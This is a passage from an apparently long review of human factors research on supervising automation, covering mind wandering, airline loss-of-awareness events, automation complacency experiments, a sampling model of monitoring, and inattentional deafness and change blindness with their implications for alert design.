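Mind wandering is psychologists' term for thoughts unrelated to the task at hand. It can be deliberate or not, and people are often unaware that they are doing it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review, cites studies that put it at between 24% and 60% of people's time. It is more frequent in long, easy and monotonous tasks, such as watching automation that works.

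Casner and Schooler studied unrelated thoughts in pilots flying simulated approaches by asking them at set moments what they were thinking about. According to Gouraud and colleagues, pilots were more prone to such thoughts at higher levels of automation when they had no tasks to do on the system. They tended to spend the time freed by the automation thinking about other things instead of planning ahead. Mumaw and Billman report from the same work that pilots seemed able to limit their mind wandering when they expected a short period in which monitoring would be important. That should help more with a landing, which pilots can anticipate, than with a failure during a quiet cruise.

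People's minds may wander because they trust the automation, in which case they should wander less when it keeps making mistakes. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. Each supervised a simulated drone in two sessions of about 50 minutes on different days. About every 45 seconds, the drone's autopilot met a group of obstacles and chose a way round. Participants clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre, and pressed another button if the drone was about to hit something. The autopilot chose wrongly 27 times out of 67 in one session and five times in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been attending to when it appeared.

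Participants were thinking about something unrelated to the task 36% of the time and about something loosely related, such as their own performance, another 28%, which left about a third of the time for the task itself. Unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. They were no more frequent with the more reliable autopilot, even though participants trusted it more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one). Participants who trusted the autopilot more also did not report more unrelated thoughts.

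This result counts against the idea that mind wandering is simply a by-product of trust, but not decisively. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even the "reliable" autopilot failed on 7% of obstacle groups, which would be intolerable in an airliner, so the experiment compared an unreliable system with an even less reliable one. Participants also had to click about every 20 seconds on average, more often than in most supervision. Gouraud and colleagues point out that their participants were novices and that complacency may take longer to develop. They suggest instead that people disengage when they no longer feel that their actions control what happens. An occasional mistake by the autopilot would not restore that feeling. If they are right, giving a supervisor something useful to decide might keep her mind on the task better than reminding her that the system can fail.

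The experiment does not show that participants missed more of the autopilot's errors when their minds wandered. They caught about 23 of the 27 errors in one session and 4.6 of the five in the other. (The published text attaches these figures to the wrong sessions, as the error counts make clear.) Only 13 of the questions came within ten seconds of an encounter with obstacles, and none of those followed a failure to prevent a collision. Participants did seem less engaged when their minds had wandered. They rated the task as less demanding, and their pupils were smaller.

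Pupil size could in principle help a camera detect mind wandering, but the difference was so slight that a reminder based on it would be wrong nearly as often as it was right. Pupils averaged 3.93 millimetres when people were focused and 3.75 during unrelated thoughts, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations after allowing for individual differences. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the pupil would be smaller at a randomly chosen moment of unrelated thought than at a randomly chosen focused moment only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

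Recordings of brain activity give better evidence that the mind can shut out the task. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021) used much the same drone task but added occasional beeps, to which participants had to respond within a second. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each beep. In the 15 participants with usable data, an early component of that response, linked to hearing, was weaker when they were thinking about something unrelated to the task. Thoughts loosely related to the task did not weaken it. The response to a continuous background noise did not change either, so the brain had not stopped processing sound altogether. Mind wandering may therefore reduce the effect of a brief alert on a supervisor before she can consider what it means.

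### When airline crews lost track of the aircraft

The most systematic evidence from real operations comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US partnership of government and industry. In 2014 it analysed 18 airliner accidents and incidents from 1998 to 2009. The pilots lost track of the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) in nine of them, and of its energy, mainly its airspeed, in the other nine. Mumaw, Billman and Feary re-examined these events for NASA in *Factors that Influenced Airplane State Awareness Accidents and Incidents* (2019). Distraction was a factor in all 18. Mumaw and Billman wrote in a later paper that in each case the crew's attention had moved away from managing the flight path before they lost track of the aircraft's state.

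The word "distraction" covers two different things here. In some events the crew decided to do something else, such as completing paperwork or investigating an unusual indication. In others a pilot focused on so few events or instruments that he could not attend to anything else, sometimes because he was spatially disoriented. The safety team calls this "channelized attention", and it is much closer to tunnelling. The count of 18 out of 18 therefore shows that attention was in the wrong place, but it is not evidence that the most common reason is crews choosing to do something else.

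A high count was also to be expected, because the team chose events in which pilots had lost track of the aircraft, and pilots who watch the airspeed closely seldom fail to notice it falling. Crews do paperwork on thousands of flights that end normally. To estimate how much diverted attention raises the risk, researchers would need to know how often it occurs on those flights too.

The team identified between six and 11 contributing factors in each event, so attention was never the only problem. In 17 of the 18 events, the pilots probably could not see the horizon or the ground because of cloud or darkness. In 14 they misunderstood the automation or did not know what it was doing, and in five they had invalid data, for example from a faulty sensor. Some pilots made control inputs that worsened the situation, and some colleagues saw this but did not intervene. Mumaw and Billman also list impaired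 crew members and poor safety culture at airlines.

A brief lapse of attention can become serious. On a Kenya Airways flight in 2007, the pilot tried to engage the autopilot and did not realise that it had not engaged. The aircraft was slightly out of balance and began to roll, and the crew did not recognise this until it had banked 35 degrees. On a clear day, the tilting horizon might have alerted them much sooner. Boeing's 737 now warns pilots if they try to engage the autopilot and it does not respond, which alerts them even if they are thinking about something else.

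Alerts are supposed to catch the lapses that crews do not catch themselves. In *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019) examined how alerting worked in 28 events of this kind. They divided the process into five steps, from the alert itself to the crew's recovery of the aircraft, and found that at least one step had failed in every event. Sometimes there was no alert. On a Provincial Airlines flight in 2005, for example, the aircraft slowed dangerously in a climb without any low-speed warning.

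## Divided attention and the monitoring of reliable automation

A person supervising automation can miss a failure while doing the work she was given, because the job includes other tasks. A pilot may have to steer, manage fuel and talk to a controller while checking an automated system that monitors the engines. How much she misses should depend on what the tasks compete for. Psychologists have three main accounts of what that is: one limited capacity, several separate resources, or a bottleneck that handles one task at a time.

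### What tasks compete for

Daniel Kahneman, in *Attention and Effort* (1973), treated attention as a single pool of mental effort. All tasks draw on this pool, and performance suffers when together they demand more than it holds. How much a second task interferes with monitoring should therefore depend on its difficulty rather than its kind. A tense conversation should make a supervisor miss about as many changes on a display as reading an equally demanding document, except for those she misses because she is looking at the document. Steering along a straight, empty road should barely affect her monitoring.

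Some results fit this well. In Strayer's billboard experiment, drivers took in less while talking on the phone, even though a conversation does not use the eyes, so talking and seeing must share something.

Wickens proposed instead that people have several resources. Seeing and hearing use different ones, as do processing words and making spatial judgements, and understanding a situation and carrying out a response. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource. On this account, a supervisor watching a gauge can talk fairly safely but should not read. Steering falls in between, because it needs the eyes and spatial judgement but can be done with peripheral vision. The best-known support is a 1972 experiment by Alan Allport and colleagues, in which pianists sight-read music while repeating aloud a passage they heard through headphones. They did both nearly as well as either alone,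 which a single pool of resources could allow only if it were very large.

The third account is that one mental step, usually taken to be the choice of a response, can handle only one task at a time. When two signals arrive in quick succession and each needs a response, people respond late to the second, and the delay grows as the gap between the signals shrinks. Levy, Pashler and Boer found in 2006 that people in simulated driving braked later for the car in front if they had just begun a simple choice task. A supervisor who is talking should therefore be slow only while she is deciding what to say. Reading also delays her while her eyes are away from what she is supervising. Steering requires a stream of small decisions, each of which briefly blocks the others.

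These delays last a fraction of a second. They matter to a driver who has to brake at once, but they cannot explain why a supervisor misses something that stays on the screen for ten seconds. To explain that, the bottleneck account also needs a claim about when people choose to switch back. All three accounts predict that adding tasks will cause misses, but none explains why people with the same tasks differ in how well they monitor, as they did in the most influential experiment on complacency.

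### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine watched for engine malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes the set-up in detail because he used a close copy of it. The display showed four engine gauges with moving pointers. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the centre of its gauge. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the pointer returned within four seconds. If it did not, the red light stayed off and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had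 ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before it reset and the computer recorded a miss.

The experiment varied the automation's reliability. For one group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes (87.5%), and for another it caught nine (56.25%). For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people were detecting substantially fewer automation failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it alternated. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability had no effect.

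The second experiment shows that the shifted pointers were easy enough to see. People missed them only when they also had to attend to tracking and fuel, as expected if their attention was divided. But the workload cannot be the whole explanation, because the alternating group had the same tasks and detected many more failures. That group evidently had enough attention to monitor better, and in Prinzel's version it did so without doing worse on the fuel task, where errors were about the same under constant and alternating reliability. The constant groups seem to have had spare attention that they did not give to the gauges.

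The strangest result is that the group with constantly poor automation monitored about as badly as the group with constantly good automation. The poor automation left seven malfunctions to catch every ten minutes, compared with two for the good automation and an average of 4.5 for the alternating group. If people simply looked more often where they expected events, as in SEEV, the group with poor automation should have monitored best. However, the groups were small, with 40 people spread over two experiments, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

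Prinzel's explanation is what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms an early impression of something and doesn't reconsider it while it keeps behaving the same way. On this account, people have reason to reconsider automation that suddenly gets worse, but not automation that fails at a steady rate. The data also fit the simpler idea that any noticeable change in a system draws attention back to it for a while.

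### Later results

An earlier experiment had found no such complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), as Prinzel recounts, had people control simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid failed once early and once late. Growing complacency should have made people slower to respond to the second failure, but they were faster. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to the short session and to participants having only one task. The first reason is weak, since the four sessions in Parasuraman's experiment also totalled two hours and complacency had appeared after 20 minutes. The second is consistent with what Parasuraman and colleagues found when monitoring was the only task.

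Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen, to test whether people had missed failures because the gauges were in a corner. Constant reliability still led to poor monitoring. In a later study, Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots for either 30 or 60 minutes, and again found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

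Other results complicate the claim that the level of reliability does not matter. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found in two studies that monitoring got worse as reliability rose, as the monitoring task became more complex and as people gained experience with the system. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. The safest reading is that consistency and high reliability both harm monitoring, and that the 1993 experiments were too small to show the effect of high reliability.

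Prinzel's own replication was only partly successful. He scored 30 people, most of them student pilots, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection with no false alarms). They averaged 0.86 with alternating reliability and 0.77 with constant reliability. If nobody raised a false alarm, these scores mean people caught about 71% and 54% of the failures. But the difference came from the half of the group who had expressed less confidence in their ability to do a monitoring task, while the other half did about equally well under both conditions.

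When the work became harder, Prinzel's participants could hand the tracking task over to the automation. None of the confident people did, but 87% of the less confident did, and he reports that the less confident then performed better. This supports the divided-attention account, because giving up one task helped with the others. It also suggests that people's confidence in their own monitoring is a poor predictor of how well they will monitor when the workload is high.

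### Complacency as a shift of attention

Researchers first described complacency as a psychological state. Earl Wiener, who helped make it a research topic, defined it in 1981 as one with "a low index of suspicion". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and explained complacency mainly through attention instead. As Merritt and colleagues summarise the definition, complacency requires that a person is monitoring an automated system, that they monitor it less often than some standard, and that their performance fails as a result.

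In this account, people with both manual and automated tasks shift their attention towards the manual ones. Neglecting a manual task has effects they notice immediately, while neglecting reliable automation seldom does. The longer the automation runs without trouble, the less worthwhile checking it seems, until it fails while nobody is looking. The effect disappears when monitoring is the only task because no other task draws attention away.

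Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They connected it with automation bias, in which people who use a decision aid fail to act because the aid did not prompt them, or take a wrong action because it did. This bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

Eye tracking supports the account. Merritt and colleagues cite three studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the automation was doing. The central gauges did not help, which suggests that distance from the centre of gaze was not the main problem, though a person tracking a target in one window can still ignore the window beside it.

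*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation in which a network of simple units learns from experience. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the recovery people show when they get manual control back from time to time. It has no feelings of self-satisfaction, so learning alone may be enough to produce complacent behaviour. But the simulation reproduced results that were already known, and a model with a different mechanism might have done so too.

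### Why a good observer also misses failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's definition refers to a standard, and in 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that research on complacency had mostly done without one. Researchers had counted missed failures and inferred that people were monitoring too little. The objection runs as follows:

1. A supervisor with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so she has to sample each source of information from time to time.
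2. How often she should look at a source depends on how often it fails, what a missed failure costs, and what she gives up by looking.
3. Reliable automation seldom fails, so other things being equal she should seldom look at it.
4. Even if she looks exactly as often as she should, some failures will begin and end between looks.
5. A missed failure therefore does not show that she was looking too rarely.

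A small model gives an idea of how many failures a good observer would miss. Suppose the supervisor's looks come at random moments, because her other tasks decide when she is free, and average r per second. A failure stays visible for D seconds, so she misses it with probability e^(−rD). As in the calculation for tunnelling, k is the cost of a look and λ the rate at which failures arrive, but c is now the cost of a miss. The total cost per second is

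kr + λc·e^(−rD)

This is lowest when e^(−rD) = k/(λcD). The left-hand side is the miss rate, so the right-hand side gives the share of failures that the best possible supervisor would miss. If it is 1 or more, she should not look at all.

This example uses failures that last ten seconds, as in Prinzel's experiment. It also assumes, with invented figures, that each look takes one second from other work and that missing a failure is as bad as losing two minutes of that work.

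| Failures the automation leaves per ten minutes | Best average gap between looks | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.8 seconds | 7% |
| 2 | 7.2 seconds | 25% |
| 1 | 14.4 seconds | 50% |
| 0.5 or fewer | Never look | 100% |

A person who supervised very reliable automation perfectly could thus miss every failure, and an experimenter who counted only misses would call her extremely complacent. The result depends heavily on how harmful a miss is. If each miss were ten times as harmful, the best supervisor would miss only 2.5% of failures when there were two every ten minutes. Missing an autopilot failure near the ground is enormously harmful, so the third premise is little excuse for a pilot who rarely checks the altitude.

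The objection also depends on the timing of the looks. A supervisor who could look at the gauges exactly every ten seconds would catch every failure, and with these costs that would be the best policy at both reliability levels in the 1993 experiments. The objection is therefore strongest when other tasks keep the supervisor from looking at regular intervals, or when nobody knows how long a failure will remain visible.

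Moray and Inagaki's argument shows that misses are not proof of complacency, but it does not explain the 1993 results. The group with constantly poor automation did not miss the fewest failures, as it should have with random looks, and the groups did not do equally well, as they should have with regular looks.

Bagheri and Jamieson built an explicit standard for this kind of task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the standard required. That alone would suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get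 used to automation that works. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore conclude that complacency does not explain the poor performance. The participants may have been learning how to manage three tasks at once.

To judge whether a person was complacent, investigators need to know how often she looked at the automation before it failed, and they need a standard set in advance from the likely failures and their consequences. If she looked less often than the standard, she was complacent, whether or not anything went wrong. If she met the standard but was looking elsewhere during the failure, she was unlucky. If she was looking at the gauge and did not respond, looking more often would not have helped. Moray called monitoring at the right rate "eutactic" and monitoring above that rate "scepticism", which can lead a supervisor to neglect her other work.

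The recordings from the Tempe crash come close to meeting these requirements. They show how much of the drive the operator spent looking down, so the claim that she monitored too little does not depend on her failure to see the pedestrian.

### Is complacency only a label?

Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). In the 1993 task, for example, a green light continued to show "OK" during every failure.

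Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of what is wrong with much of the field. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They recommend studying what people do and relying less on uncertain inferences about their states of mind.

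The 1987 Detroit crash illustrates the first two charges. *Executive Control* presents it as a case of interruption, whereas Prinzel attributes it partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation to prepare the aircraft for takeoff. Both accounts are consistent with the flaps being in the wrong position, so that outcome does not favour either. Blaming complacency for a crew's failure to check something is also circular if that failure is the evidence that they were complacent.

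In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three related ideas that critics had also called folk models. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these ideas, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that they are distinct from performance. For example, a pilot can report a heavy workload and still fly well.

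This defence extends to complacency if the term means looking less often than a standard set beforehand, but the critics are right if it means missing failures. Under the first definition, observation can disprove a claim of complacency, since a person may miss a failure despite looking often enough. This definition also roughly follows what Dekker and Hollnagel recommend, because it describes behaviour and leaves the state of mind open. But complacency defined this way is no longer an explanation. Investigators who establish that a supervisor looked too rarely still have to find out whether other tasks, trust, boredom or the design of the display was responsible.

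To show that complacency affects monitoring, researchers would have to measure the two separately. Merritt and colleagues tried to do this by giving 475 people an online questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about the need to monitor it. Only the second predicted how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations (r = −0.42, or about 18% of the variance). An older questionnaire, which mostly measures trust, added nothing to that prediction. But the study did not observe actual monitoring, and people who say that monitoring matters little can be expected to say that they would do little of it.

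## Alarms not heard and changes looked at but not seen

A supervisor can look at the right gauge at the right moment and still miss a failure, which neither poor scanning nor complacency explains. Nor do they explain a missed alarm, because a sound reaches the ears wherever the person is looking. Psychologists call it inattentional deafness when a person fails to notice an audible sound because another task has taken up their attention.

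### Load theory

The best-known explanation is load theory, which Nilli Lavie and Yehoshua Tsal proposed in the 1990s. *Reduction in Distraction Due to Perceptual Load* (Snowden and Gray, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that attention has a limited capacity and that people cannot choose to leave part of it unused. Attention goes first to whatever is relevant to the task, and any left over goes automatically to irrelevant things. An easy visual task therefore leaves people able to notice other things, but one that requires a lot of perceiving (a high perceptual load) does not, and so should make them less distractible.

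If seeing and hearing share a capacity, demanding visual work should make people miss alarms. If each sense has its own resources, as Wickens proposed, such work should have little effect on hearing.

The theory is less clear about cognitive load, mental work such as arithmetic or holding things in memory. According to *The effects of visual working memory load on detection and neural processing*, the theory at first predicted that cognitive load has the opposite effect to perceptual load. Its proponents later revised this, and experiments have tended to find that the two kinds of load have similar effects. Since the theory has accommodated both predictions, a designer who wants to know whether mental arithmetic makes pilots miss alarms has to rely on experiments.

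### Tones missed during visual tasks

In 2011 Macdonald and Lavie asked people to judge a cross that appeared briefly on a screen. The easy task was to judge the colour of its arms, and the hard one was to judge which arm was slightly longer. On the last trial a tone sounded with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether people had noticed it. Utz, Knauss and Carbon (2022), in *The unnoticed zoo*, report that 21 of 28 people noticed the tone under low load and only seven did under high load. Judging colour and judging length are different kinds of task, so Macdonald and Lavie also ran a version in which everyone compared lengths and only the size of the difference varied. The effect was weaker but still present, according to Scientific American's *Hey, Did You Hear?*

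Some people may have heard the tone but forgotten it or been too unsure to say yes. Operators also know that alarms exist. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, therefore told people to listen for a tone and played it many times while they searched for an X or an N in a ring of six letters shown for a tenth of a second. Participants detected 82% of the tones when the other letters were small Os, but only 45% when they were angular letters such as K and W. False reports of a tone rose from 2% to 9%, so people had not simply become more reluctant to report one. The effect persisted when participants responded to the tone before the letter, and when half the trials contained a tone.

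These experiments show that visual work can impair hearing, but the danger to a pilot is smaller than their results suggest. Raveh and Lavie's tone was 20 decibels quieter than the white noise around it, and designers make real alarms much easier to hear.

### Alarms missed in flying and air traffic tasks

Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, used a task closer to flying. Fifteen male students watched short videos of a simplified cockpit display and decided whether the aircraft could land. In easy trials they only had to check whether two moving cursors ended up near the centre of their scales. In hard trials the heading and wind were unfavourable, and the cursors had to be closer to the centre the worse these conditions were. A tone sounded during each video. The students had to ignore the common tone and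 report a rare one, which served as the alarm.

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, varied how hard people had to think separately from how much they had to look at. In a simulated air traffic task, twenty students guided either one or two aircraft along a route, calculating the headings mentally. Either a few or 21 other aircraft surrounded the route, and the students had to click on any that showed a flashing alert. They also had to report a rare tone that was an octave higher than the common one.

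*Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, 2022) describes the third experiment, in which 24 student pilots made six landings in a glider simulator and reported alarm tones about 20 decibels louder than the background. In the later part of each approach, they also counted backwards in threes.

| Experiment | Alarms missed with no other task | Missed under lower load | Missed under higher load | Effect size of load (partial η²) |
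|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raveh and Lavie, first experiment | | 18% | 55% | 0.33 |
| Giraudet and colleagues | 3% | 22% | 32% | not given |
| Causse and colleagues, cognitive load | 2% | 29% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Massé and colleagues | | 16% | 39% | 0.88 |

Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to other factors. The first value is not comparable with the others because Raveh and Lavie tested different people under each load, while the other two teams tested the same people under both.

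The jump from 3% to 22% in Giraudet's experiment overstates the effect of attention. With the landing task, students had to give their landing decision before reporting the alarm, so some may have forgotten the alarm or failed to make the second response. The 10-percentage-point difference between easy and hard trials is a fairer estimate. The two tones were also less than half a semitone apart.

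In the air traffic task, the number of surrounding aircraft made no difference to how many alarms people missed. However, the extra aircraft did not move or produce more flashing alerts, so they may not have added much perceptual load. The result for cognitive load also has weaknesses. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a run, so some of the extra misses could be due to time on the task. Students also lost points for mistakes with the aircraft but not for missing a tone, so giving the tones less attention may have been a reasonable choice, as in some of the experiments on tunnelling.

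Mental arithmetic was probably an important cause of the misses. In an earlier version of the task, the software calculated the headings, and people missed only about 6% of the alarms. Causse and colleagues also changed the number of aircraft, but even students guiding a single aircraft missed 29% when they had to do the calculations.

Trained pilots miss alarms too. Utz and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Dehais's team in which an alarm sounded while 14 pilots were dealing with wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind, during a landing. Eight did not notice the alarm, and seven of those eight continued the landing when they should have broken it off. The evidence from real flight is thinner. Massé and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots counted sounds while flying four identical circuits, both in a simulator and in a real aircraft. Their counts were less accurate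 in the second half of the experiment, but they may have heard the sounds and lost count.

Some people may be better at noticing alarms than others. In *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 84 students who were not pilots a landing task similar to Giraudet's. The students' ability to keep updating what they held in memory predicted how well they detected alarms (r = 0.63), but the number of items they could hold did not. However, the updating test required them to follow spoken letters and moving squares at the same time, so it also tested how well they could listen while watching.

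### Brain responses to missed alarms

A pilot who does not respond to an alarm may still have heard it. Giraudet and colleagues mention two explanations other than inattentional deafness: repeated false alarms can make pilots distrust an alarm, and a loud alarm can be so stressful that pilots try to silence it before working out what it means. Brain recordings might distinguish these cases from inattentional deafness.

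Giraudet's team used scalp electrodes to measure two brain responses. The N100 occurs about 100 milliseconds after a sound and reflects early analysis of it. The P300 occurs at roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds and reflects recognition that an awaited event has happened. The N100 did not change reliably with load, but the P300 to the alarm, measured towards the back of the head, averaged 6.1 microvolts when students could ignore the landing task, 1.6 in easy trials and −0.8 in hard ones. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the students' brains processed the sound normally at first but had too little capacity left for the later stage.

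The P300 is not a simple marker of whether a person heard the alarm, though. If it had appeared at full strength for every alarm that students reported and not at all for the 32% they missed, the average would have been about 4.3 microvolts, which is higher than the measured average. The response must therefore have weakened even for alarms that students reported. Massé and colleagues compared detected and missed alarms directly and found no reliable difference in the P300. A program trained on each pilot's brain rhythms was more successful. It classified 76% of alarms correctly on average, compared with the team's chance level of 61%. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 90% between pilots, so it would be useless in a cockpit for some of them.

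Visual work may also disrupt earlier stages of hearing. *Auditory Figure-Ground Segregation Is Impaired by High Visual Load* describes a brain response that distinguishes a pattern of sound from its background. Under low visual load, this response was detectable 33 milliseconds after the pattern began, compared with 185 milliseconds under high load. In Gouraud's drone task, unrelated thoughts also weakened an early response to beeps, so Giraudet's finding of an unchanged N100 may not apply to every kind of inattention.

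### Experiments that found no effect of load

Murphy, Fraenkel and Dalton, in *Perceptual load does not modulate auditory distractor processing*, used a listening task as the main task and found no effect of load in four experiments. In the first two, people listened for a P or a T among letters spoken by a woman, while a man's voice from one side said P or T. The woman's other letters were all X in the easy version. In the hard version they varied, and some sounded like P and T. People responded about 35 milliseconds more slowly when the man's letter differed from the target than when it matched, and this delay was the same in both versions.

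In the other two experiments, people judged a sound in one ear by its length alone or by both its length and pitch. On the last trial, an unexpected word played in the other ear. Across the two experiments, 10 of 36 people failed to recognise the word under high load and 9 of 36 under low load.

These numbers are enough to rule out an effect as large as Macdonald and Lavie's, but not a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points fewer misses under high load to 23 points more. An increase of 10 points, as in Giraudet's experiment, could easily have gone undetected.

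Murphy and colleagues suggest that people always have some spare capacity for hearing. People can focus their eyes on a small area but cannot shut out other sounds as completely, which would suit a sense that gives early warning of danger. This does not explain why Raveh and Lavie's visual task made people miss tones. Perhaps the senses share a limited capacity, which the visual tasks exhausted and the listening tasks did not. But in one of Murphy's experiments, the hard version of the listening task added 0.7 seconds to each decision, so it should have used up some shared capacity too.

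The disagreement may depend on how researchers make listening difficult. In Murphy's experiments, people attended to one sound at a time. *Missing a Trick* reports an experiment in which people searched for a target among several sounds playing at once from different places. The more sounds there were, the less often they noticed an additional one. Hearing can evidently run out of capacity when enough sounds overlap, as they do in a control room when several alarms go off together.

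Load theory has also been challenged in vision, where it began. Snowden and Gray ran six experiments with letters on a screen and never found that high load reduced distraction. In the first, a conflicting letter in the centre impaired performance by 197 milliseconds under low load and 202 under high load, on a measure that combined speed and errors. Many earlier studies had found the predicted reduction, so these six do not refute the theory, but they make it a less secure basis for design. Whether or not the theory is right, participants in the alarm experiments missed more alarms when they had more mental work to do.

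### Changes that people looked at and missed

In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students defended a simulated warship. They watched aircraft on a radar screen, classified each from five properties and fired missiles at the hostile ones. In every four-minute run, eight aircraft that had seemed harmless or uncertain turned hostile. A change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds. An eye tracker recorded whether the student had looked at the aircraft in that time.

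Students who had only the radar display missed 13% of these changes, although they looked at 89% of the aircraft involved. Even if they missed every change to the other 11%, they must have looked at the aircraft and still missed the change in at least 2% of all cases.

A student could not tell that an aircraft had become hostile just by looking at it. The aircraft changed speed or direction on the radar, but so did some harmless ones, so the student had to select it and reread its properties to be sure. Some students may have noticed a change and decided it was not worth checking. Vallières and colleagues count such errors of understanding and decision as change blindness, along with failures to notice the change. The difference matters for design because a more conspicuous signal would help a supervisor who did not notice the change but not one who misjudged it.

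About half of the students had a change-history table beside the radar. It listed every change, with the time and the aircraft concerned, so that students could catch up on any they had missed. Earlier studies had found that the table helped people whose only task was to spot changes, but it did not help in the warship task. Students with the table missed 15% of the critical changes, which is not reliably different from the 13% missed by students without it, but they were significantly more likely to miss changes they had looked at. They also let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and rated the task as more mentally demanding (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3).

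In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to spot changes. Those with the table now missed far fewer changes and found the task easier than those without it, so the table was useful to people who had time to read it. The students defending the ship in the first experiment looked at the table only 2.4% of the time, and three-quarters of the changes it listed were unimportant.

### Adding alerts

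A designer should therefore test a new alert while people do all their other work, because testing it alone could give the opposite answer. Filtering out unimportant changes would probably have helped the students with the table, though Vallières and colleagues did not test this.

Another common precaution is to add a second alert in case the supervisor misses the first. How much this helps depends on whether the same lapse of attention causes both misses. In Giraudet's hard trials, students missed 32% of the alarm tones and 25% of the red circles that served as visual alarms. If those misses were independent, students would miss a tone and a circle presented together only 8% of the time. If every missed circle coincided with a missed tone, they would miss both 25% of the time, and adding the tone would not help. The experiment never presented the two together, so its data cannot show which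 figure is closer.

Utz and colleagues describe a study by Wayand and colleagues that supports the pessimistic figure. People watched a basketball video like the one with the gorilla, except that a woman walked in and scraped her nails on a chalkboard. Overall, 44% noticed neither the woman nor the noise, and strengthening or removing the sound made no difference.

An alert may work better if it comes through something the supervisor is already attending to. Utz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel in which people heard two conversations at once, one between women and one between men. Partway through, a man spent 19 seconds repeating that he was a gorilla. Of the people following the women, 70% did not notice him, compared with only 10% of those following the men. A supervisor following a radio conversation might similarly notice a spoken warning on that channel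 sooner than a chime elsewhere. The robot operators noticed their low battery when the message replaced the video they were watching.

### What eye tracking can certify

Eye tracking can show that a supervisor did not read a display, but it cannot show that she took in what she looked at. A long look is somewhat better evidence that she did than a short one. In the warship task without the table, students looked for 1.7 seconds at aircraft whose changes they detected and for 0.7 seconds at those whose changes they looked at but missed. Some of the extra time probably came after they had noticed the change, because they also had to look at an aircraft to deal with it.

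Gaze is even less informative about whether people notice sounds. In the air traffic task, the length of the last fixation before an alarm did not predict whether a student would miss it. The students' pupils were smaller before missed alarms, which Causse and colleagues interpret as a sign of a brief lapse in attention. However, their analysis pooled 800 alarms from 20 students, so the difference may arise partly because students with generally smaller pupils missed more alarms.

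A supervisor's response to an alert is better evidence than her gaze that she took it in, provided that the response depends on what the alert means. Silencing an alarm shows only that she heard a noise. If she has to enter the correct altitude or name the stuck valve, her answer also shows whether she understood the problem.

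## Failures of automation that come without a warning

Some failures of automation give the supervisor no alert to respond to, so she has to find them herself.

### What counts as a silent failure
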